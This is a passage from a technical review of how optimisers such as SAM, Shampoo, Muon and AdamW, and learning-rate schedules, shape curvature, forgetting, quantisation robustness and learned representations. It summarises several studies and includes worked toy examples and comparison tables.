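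In controlled follow-up experiments on a model with 160 million weights, decaying the learning rate led to similar quantisation error after runs of very different lengths, so the amount of data had little effect on that error. The Hessian trace stayed steady at a constant learning rate and jumped during decay. Two models with similar pretraining loss could still perform differently at low precision, where the one trained with the larger peak learning rate did better.

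Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured separately how far rounding moved the weights and how curved the loss was. Rounding moved the weights farther in models trained with larger learning rates, but the loss rose less because lower curvature more than offset the greater distance. They also averaged the weights from several points in a run at constant learning rate. At full precision the averaged model was worse than one whose learning rate had decayed, but at three bits it was as good or better.

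Pretraining without learning rate decay can improve a model's performance after fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several schedules in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and optimised the fine-tuning learning rate for each. With a constant rate, the pretraining loss was 0.071 higher than with the best alternative for the smaller model and 0.127 higher for the larger. But after fine-tuning, the constant-rate models had the highest average scores, by 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively.

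The trace was two to three times higher in the models trained with learning-rate decay. Across the 1-billion-weight models, its correlation with the score after fine-tuning was −0.709. Yano and colleagues note that the sample is small. Every high-trace model in it was also trained with decay, so the correlation doesn't distinguish the effect of curvature from other effects of decay.

### Does measured curvature explain the gain?

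Watts and colleagues checked their approximation on the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on StarCoder. They calculated ½ΔᵀHΔ from the change in weights and compared it with the actual increase in loss. The formula usually overestimated forgetting. It was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates and for models with little pretraining, and more accurate for SAM than for AdamW. It was therefore least reliable for heavily pretrained AdamW models, whose large increases in loss are the most important to explain.

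Watts and colleagues also measured κ after fine-tuning at one fixed learning rate. κ rose with the number of pretraining tokens under both optimisers, but it was lower and rose more slowly with SAM. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also lowered κ. They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss along the direction of fine-tuning, rather than by reducing how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

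Lower curvature is a plausible cause, but these measurements don't fully establish it. As Watts and colleagues point out, the direction of fine-tuning depends on the pretrained model, so κ depends on both the model and its fine-tuning run. Comparing models at one fine-tuning learning rate also doesn't control for how much each one learns. When the formula predicts too much forgetting, a lower prediction need not mean an equal drop in actual forgetting, so the curvature results support the direction of the effect better than its size.

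### The same function with different weights

Two models can compute the same function but differ in how well they resist later changes to their weights. For example, the two-weight rectifier network f(x) = a·relu(bx) computes the same function with weights (a, b) = (10, 0.1) as with (1, 1), but the same small change to b alters the output ten times as much in the first case. *Neural Teleportation* (2020) extends such rescalings to networks of any architecture.

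This doesn't yet show that the sharper copy forgets more at equal fine-tuning loss. In the two-weight network, the outputs depend only on the product ab, so reaching a given new product harms performance on the old task equally, whichever pair fine-tuning starts from. The sharper copy just gets there with a smaller change in the weights.

With more weights, rescaling can also change which function fine-tuning reaches. Take the linear network

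f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂,

with both products equal to 1. In a balanced copy, all four weights are 1. In a lopsided copy, a₂ is 3 and b₂ is 1/3. Now fine-tune each with small gradient steps until the output for the input (1, 1) has risen by 0.1. Gradient descent changes each product in proportion to aᵢ² + bᵢ², so the balanced copy changes both by 0.05, while the lopsided copy changes the first by 0.018 and the second by 0.082.

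The table shows how much the old loss, which is half the mean squared error, rises for two kinds of pretraining data. The inputs are independent with mean 0. In the first case both have variance 1, and in the second x₁ has variance 10.

| | Trace, equal variances | Forgetting, equal variances | Trace, x₁ has variance 10 | Forgetting, x₁ has variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced copy | 4 | 0.0025 | 22 | 0.014 |
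| Lopsided copy | 11.1 | 0.0035 | 29.1 | 0.005 |

Both copies start with the same function and learn the new example equally well. When the variances are equal, the sharper, lopsided copy forgets more. When the first input matters more to the old task, the lopsided copy is still sharper but forgets less, because fine-tuning mostly changes the less important product. How much a copy forgets therefore depends on how its weights encode the function and on the direction the new task moves them.

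The benefit that Watts and colleagues found could therefore come entirely from the weights rather than from the function the model computes. But the functions may differ too, because two models can make different errors and still have the same average loss, and SAM is known to change the features that other networks learn. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence about the structure of the function. They froze the networks before testing them, so resistance to weight changes couldn't affect the result. Simple rescaling of the features couldn't explain it either, because a linear classifier can undo that.

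Two of Watts and colleagues' tests rule out the simplest weight-based explanation, that SAM's advantage comes just from making some layers larger and others smaller. They scaled the random noise to the length of each layer's weights, so multiplying a whole layer by a constant, and compensating elsewhere, would multiply its noise too and leave the damage unchanged. Four-bit quantisation stores a scale for each group of weights, so its rounding error would change in the same proportion. SAM's advantage in these tests could still come from uneven rescaling of neurons within a layer.

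A more direct test would be to move an AdamW model's weights to a flatter point where it computes exactly the same function, then fine-tune or quantise it. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) uses such moves to search for flatter points at equal loss. If the moved model forgot as little as a SAM model, we could explain SAM's advantage without assuming that the two models had learned different things.

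## Different optimisers, different representations

SAM's advantage in language models might come from the weights alone, but a change of optimiser can also change what a network learns. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to judge optimisers by the solutions they lead to, as well as by speed and test error. They trace the emphasis on speed to the theory of convex losses, which have a single valley, so that optimisers differ mainly in how fast they reach the bottom. In deep networks, optimisers that take different paths can end at different minima. (Even a convex loss can leave a choice, as in the two-weight example.)

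They also argue that the architecture alone doesn't determine what a network can learn. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But its gradients tend to vanish or explode over long sequences, so gradient-based training may never reach many of the functions it can represent.

One objection is that changing the network's parametrisation could produce the same bias as changing the optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues accept this and give Powerpropagation as an example. It replaces each weight θ by φ|φ|^(α−1), with α greater than 1, and trains φ. Weights near zero then move slowly and tend to stay there, so most of them can later be deleted. Multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of |θ| has the same effect without changing the network. For α = 2 and small steps, that power is 1, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times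 more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Changing the optimiser is more practical for someone fine-tuning a pretrained model, whose architecture is already fixed.

Another objection is that networks should discover useful structure from data, without human-designed biases. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every optimiser in use already has biases, so researchers may as well choose them deliberately.

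### From a gradient to an update

For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the weights and their gradient are both 2 × 2 matrices. Suppose the gradient G has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2, and these factors are its singular values.

SGD subtracts a multiple of G. Adam's division by recent gradient sizes leaves only the signs on the first step. Shampoo keeps running totals of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the gradients of different weights vary together. It multiplies the gradient on each side by the inverse fourth root of the matching total. Muon averages recent gradients and then sets every non-zero singular value of the result to 1, using a few matrix multiplications to approximate this. On the first step, the four optimisers move the weights in proportion to these matrices:

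| Optimiser | Rows of the update | Size along (1, 1) | Size along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Adam's step ignores the weaker direction here, but that depends on the coordinates. A gradient with rows (4, 0) and (0, 2) has the same singular values, and Adam's first step on it would match Muon's. Shampoo and Muon take the same first step, but their later steps differ because Shampoo's totals include earlier gradients.

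### Shampoo on sequences of digit tasks

Pascanu and colleagues support their position with two very small experiments, which they compare to thought experiments. In the first, they trained networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, and started all three from the same weights in each of ten runs. They stopped training on each task when test error was lowest, so a poor final average over the three tasks would mostly reflect forgetting. Shampoo had the best average, and in the networks with 100 hidden neurons, its representation also had the lowest effective rank.

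In the second experiment, a two-layer network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, whereas with Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference. The Shampoo network also represented different digits in more distinct directions. This is compatible with a low effective rank, because ten classes need at most ten directions.

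The proposed explanation is that gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed. It therefore overshoots, and the corrections spread the representation into directions that the task doesn't need. Shampoo accounts for how weights interact, so it should overshoot less and leave more directions free for later tasks. The experimental results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly, because no experiment varied the rank of the representation while keeping the optimiser fixed.

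### Muon can miss what tasks have in common

Muon is a more important test because developers now use it to train large language models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines the drawbacks of its speed. The paper's theory covers Spectral GD, a simplified version of Muon that has no momentum and sets the singular values to exactly 1.

In a two-layer linear network, each component of the task has a strength s, and the network represents the component as a product of two weights. If both weights equal u, gradient descent with very small steps changes u at the rate u(s − u²). When u is near zero, this rate is tiny, although the loss is far from its minimum. The point u = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Spectral GD instead raises u at a constant rate until u² equals s.

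In an example with components of strength 4 and 1, and u starting at 0.01 for both, gradient descent has half learned the strong component by time 1.3 and the weak one by time 4.6. At time 2.6 it has finished the strong component but learned only 2 per cent of the weak one, so the network passes through a simpler, rank-one solution. Spectral GD learns both from the start, finishing the weak one at time 1 and the strong one at time 2. Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified attention layer, where gradient descent learns one attention head at a time and Spectral GD learns them all together.

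They then looked for tasks on which learning everything at once does harm. In one, a convolutional network learned to recognise handwritten digits, each with an extra bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. When they moved the pixel to the position for another digit, the SGD network mostly classified images by the digit and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. A linear probe could recover both features from either network, so the optimiser had changed how much the network relied on each feature. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and Muon when it was bright, as the theory would suggest if SGD favours the stronger feature. SAM also learns redundant features more evenly, which carries a similar risk.

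The clearest example is a routing task. Seven sources each have their own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and a linear network must turn each number into a fixed vector at one of seven destinations. All the routes share one hidden layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs, and both SGD and Spectral GD fitted these perfectly. The SGD network was also right on the other 35, but the Spectral GD network did poorly. The SGD network's hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the rank the task needs, while the Spectral GD network's had a much higher rank.

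Gradient descent favours the shared solution because a pathway that serves every combination receives gradients from all of them and grows fastest. Spectral GD removes this advantage by making all directions grow at the same rate.

The evidence from transformers is weaker. A two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. A jump of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. When trained with SGD, it could also continue sequences with a jump of −2, which was not in its training data, but when trained with Muon it could not. Adam and AdamW seemed to fail too, so the problem isn't specific to Muon. SGD lost its advantage when the setup included cross-entropy, layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models. In one further run, AdamW did learn the −2 jump when the heads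 and neurons started training one after another. This supports the idea that the order of learning matters, although the result varied a lot with the learning rate.

### Rare facts

Learning weak components sooner should help when they are worth learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, using facts that appear rarely in the training data. They first trained some parts of a language model with 160 million weights using Muon and the others using Adam. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 when they used Adam throughout and 3.57 when they used only Muon.

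Almost all of Muon's gain came from the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that determine what information a head passes on. Earlier research had found that models store facts mainly in these parts. The loss was 3.59 when Muon was used only on these parts, and 3.89 when it was used only on the attention matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to.

A simple model of such storage represents each subject-answer pair as a matrix and adds the matrices together. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular and one fact appears 100 times as often as another, its singular value in the first gradient is about 100 times as large. SGD keeps that ratio, while Muon makes the two values equal. Wang and colleagues prove that Muon learns all the facts almost equally well in this model. Adam's result depends on the coordinates of the vectors, for the same reason as in the 2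 × 2 example.

They then trained a model of the same size to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often, but most appeared rarely. SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. On the rare ones, Muon learned fastest and most evenly, and SGD did poorly. This is good evidence that Muon speeds up the learning of rare facts, but weaker evidence that the finished models would differ at equal loss.

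### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested larger networks on realistic data. They trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million weights on web text. They then added noise, blur and other damage to the images, and typing errors to the text. Muon performed best on average for all four models. It was also best on every kind of damage, except that SGD was slightly ahead on two kinds for ResNet-18.

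In the last layer of the vision transformer, a probe scored the correct class above the highest-scoring wrong class by an average of 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. To test transfer, the team froze the image networks and trained linear classifiers on their features for satellite photographs, food, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat the others in all eight comparisons. The language models pretrained with Muon also reached lower loss after fine-tuning on three instruction datasets, even though both groups were fine-tuned with Adam.

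These results don't contradict those of Dragutinović and colleagues, because a network that uses many features may cope better with damaged images or a new classification task and still miss a rule that connects its training tasks. The results on rank are harder to reconcile, because Muon raised the rank relative to Adam, whereas Shampoo, whose first step is the same as Muon's, lowered it relative to AdamW on the digit tasks. Averaged over layers, the effective rank of the vision transformer's representation was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. For the smaller GPT-2, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

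The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Pascanu and colleagues used the covariance of the activations, which excludes their average. The formula of Ruan and colleagues applies to the activations themselves, so a large average can make the effective rank low even when the activations vary in many directions. If the average accounts for 95 per cent of the squared activations and 100 other directions share the rest equally, the effective rank is only about 1.5. The tasks also differ greatly, and small networks that learn digits in sequence may need far fewer directions than ImageNet classifiers.

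The two Muon studies disagree more about what a high rank means than about whether it occurs. Ruan and colleagues treat it as a sign of rich features, and Dragutinović and colleagues as a sign of memorisation. The routing task needs exactly four directions, so extra ones reflect separate solutions for separate routes. But directions that a network's original task didn't need may help when the network is reused to classify cars it never learned to tell apart.

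### Equal error with different functions

When one optimiser also gives a lower loss, a difference in bias is hard to distinguish from a difference in progress. The volatility forecasts of Cortesi and colleagues largely avoid this problem because no optimiser had a clear lead. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 combinations of architecture and optimiser, only 7 differed significantly in average error. That doesn't prove the rest were equal. Typical errors were about 0.58, and the team could establish that average errors were within 0.01 of each other for 45 pairs, but within 0.002 for only one.

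The team measured the distance between two networks as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the same 564,795 new observations, in standard deviations of the forecast quantity. For fully connected networks, an Adam-trained network and a Muon-trained one were on average 0.054 apart, compared with 0.040 for repeated Adam runs and 0.012 for repeated Muon runs. For transformers, Adam and Muon networks were hardly further apart than repeated runs of one optimiser.

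Error is an insensitive measure of such differences because unrelated deviations add in squares. If one network's predictions deviate from another's by 10 per cent of the other's typical error, and the deviation is unrelated to that error, the first network's error is only 0.5 per cent higher. When two fully connected networks were trained from the same starting weights on the same batches, one with SGD and the other with Adam, their errors differed by 0.00002 and their predictions by 0.059.

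The networks also differed in how they used the 100 past daily values each received. Recurrent networks trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave noticeable weight to a band of days further back. Convolutional networks reacted differently to a large shock on the latest day.

The team tested whether such differences matter in practice by using the forecasts to rank shares by volatility and build portfolios. The portfolios from two fully connected networks earned almost the same return for their risk (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411, before costs), but one replaced 16.3 per cent of its holdings each day and the other 10.5 per cent. The test included years used to train the networks. No optimiser led to the least trading in every architecture, so the bias depended on both the optimiser and the architecture.

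Some of the difference between functions may come from the learning rate. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training a fully connected network with SGD at a tenth of its previous learning rate, its sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss kept falling. The network had not settled at a minimum, and the higher learning rate had been limiting its sharpness. Adaptive optimisers behaved differently in this test.

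### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser

An optimiser's effect on the weights can also influence which optimiser works best in later training. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained one small GPT-2 with AdamW and another with Muon. They then fine-tuned each model separately with each optimiser on mathematics, instructions and program code, using many learning rates. To measure forgetting, they compared the pretraining loss of checkpoints that had learned the new task equally well. On all three tasks, each model forgot less when it was fine-tuned with the same optimiser used to pretrain it.

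Fine-tuning both models with each optimiser separates the effect of matching the pretraining optimiser from the general merits of either optimiser. Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, also forgot less on mathematics problems when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon. The team had no suitable model of that size pretrained with Muon, so they couldn't test the other direction. Full fine-tuning with the matching optimiser also caused less forgetting than LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank correction to the weights. Earlier work had favoured LoRA after comparing the methods only at the learning rates that worked best on the new task.

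The GPT-2 models pretrained with Muon and AdamW had different weights and activations. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, so it is high when many directions have similar strength. Averaged over layers, it was 114.7 with Muon and 65.8 with AdamW. The AdamW model's activations were sparser, meaning that fewer were large at the same time.

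Liu and colleagues use these activations to explain the forgetting. They start from the curvature approximation that Watts and colleagues used for sharpness-aware pretraining. With further simplifications, forgetting in one layer is proportional to the average of ‖ΔW x‖², where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is the layer's input on pretraining data.

An example with one output and four inputs shows why the match could matter. The inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same length. An Adam-like update that changes every weight by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1 on the sparse input and 0.2 on the even one. A Muon-like update of the same length, 0.2, can change the output by up to 0.2 on either. The Adam-like update is therefore safer for a model with sparse activations. On even activations it loses this advantage, and the Muon-like update lowers the new task's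 loss at least as much for its length. The theorem behind this explanation assumes that optimisers shape activations as the team observed, so the explanation is more a plausible account than an independent prediction.

Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a lower loss on the mathematics problems than the AdamW model (3.20 versus 3.51). But when each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it, Muon had a slightly worse trade-off on mathematics, a slightly better one on code and a better one on instructions. Liu and colleagues suspected that Muon encourages rote learning. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with shuffled tokens, which a model can only memorise, and measured how often each model exactly reproduced the next eight tokens of a training sequence.

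| Optimiser | Training loss | Correct on ordinary text | Correct on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.143 | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| SGD | 2.310 | 60.3% | 1.3% |

Faster training alone can't explain this pattern, because Muon had the lowest loss and still did worst on ordinary text. The test measures recall of training text, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the models learned general patterns. Its results are consistent with those on rare facts. A fact about one invented person can't be inferred from a general pattern, so a model has to memorise it. The same tendency therefore counts as rote learning in one experiment and as better knowledge in the other.

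### Could tuning, time or unequal loss explain the differences?

The ranking of optimisers depends on what an experimenter holds equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two language models and two vision transformers, using the same starting weights and trying 23 settings in tuning. With equal amounts of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal running time, Muon did better on images, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. A setting chosen at random was expected to fall 13.7 per cent short of the best result with Muon, compared with 7.5 per cent with AdamW.

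The stage of training also affects comparisons between optimisers. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), Muon was ahead of SGD with momentum on CIFAR-10 until the learning rate fell after 80 passes through the data. SGD then caught up, and both ended at about 91.5 per cent accuracy. A researcher who compared their features before that point could have mistaken a temporary lead for a lasting bias. The gap did not close in language models. In one with 1.34 billion weights, the validation loss after a billion tokens was 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGD. Any difference between those two models' features would mostly reflect that the SGD model had barely learned to predict text.

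The studies of representations control for these problems to different degrees.

| Study | Held equal | Loss or error at the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pascanu and colleagues, rearranged digits | Starting weights, batch size | Each network's best test error on each task |
| Dragutinović and colleagues, routing task | Architecture, data | Close to zero for both |
| Wang and colleagues, web text | Architecture, data, number of steps | 3.57 with Muon, 3.92 with Adam |
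| Ruan and colleagues | Architecture, data, training and tuning budgets | Matched only in their theory |
| Cortesi and colleagues, paired runs | Starting weights, order of the data | Within 0.7 per cent |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Pretrained model, data | Equal loss on the new task |

Ruan and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer classifier, Muon gives the correct class a larger average lead than Adam does at any given training loss. But they trained their networks with equal budgets, so part of Muon's advantage on damaged inputs and new tasks could come from better performance on the original task. The routing task and the volatility forecasts are better evidence that different optimisers lead to different functions, because unequal progress can't easily explain either result. However, the routing task used a tiny linear network, and the volatility forecasts used very noisy data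 and different learning rates.

In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared networks at equal training loss. They varied the power p in Adam's denominator from 0, which gives SGD with momentum, to ½, which gives Adam. If two weights have typical gradients of 1 and 0.1, the ratio of their steps is 10 to 1 at p = 0, about 3 to 1 at p = ¼, and 1 to 1 at p = ½. At equal loss, most of the learning rate's effect on their measurements disappeared, but p still affected how training divided its updates among the weights.

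Some of that persistence follows from the formula, because p directly sets the relative size of the updates. Despite the result for the learning rate, changing it can still change the learned function. Mulayoff and colleagues' networks all ended close to a minimum, but those trained with larger learning rates computed smoother functions.
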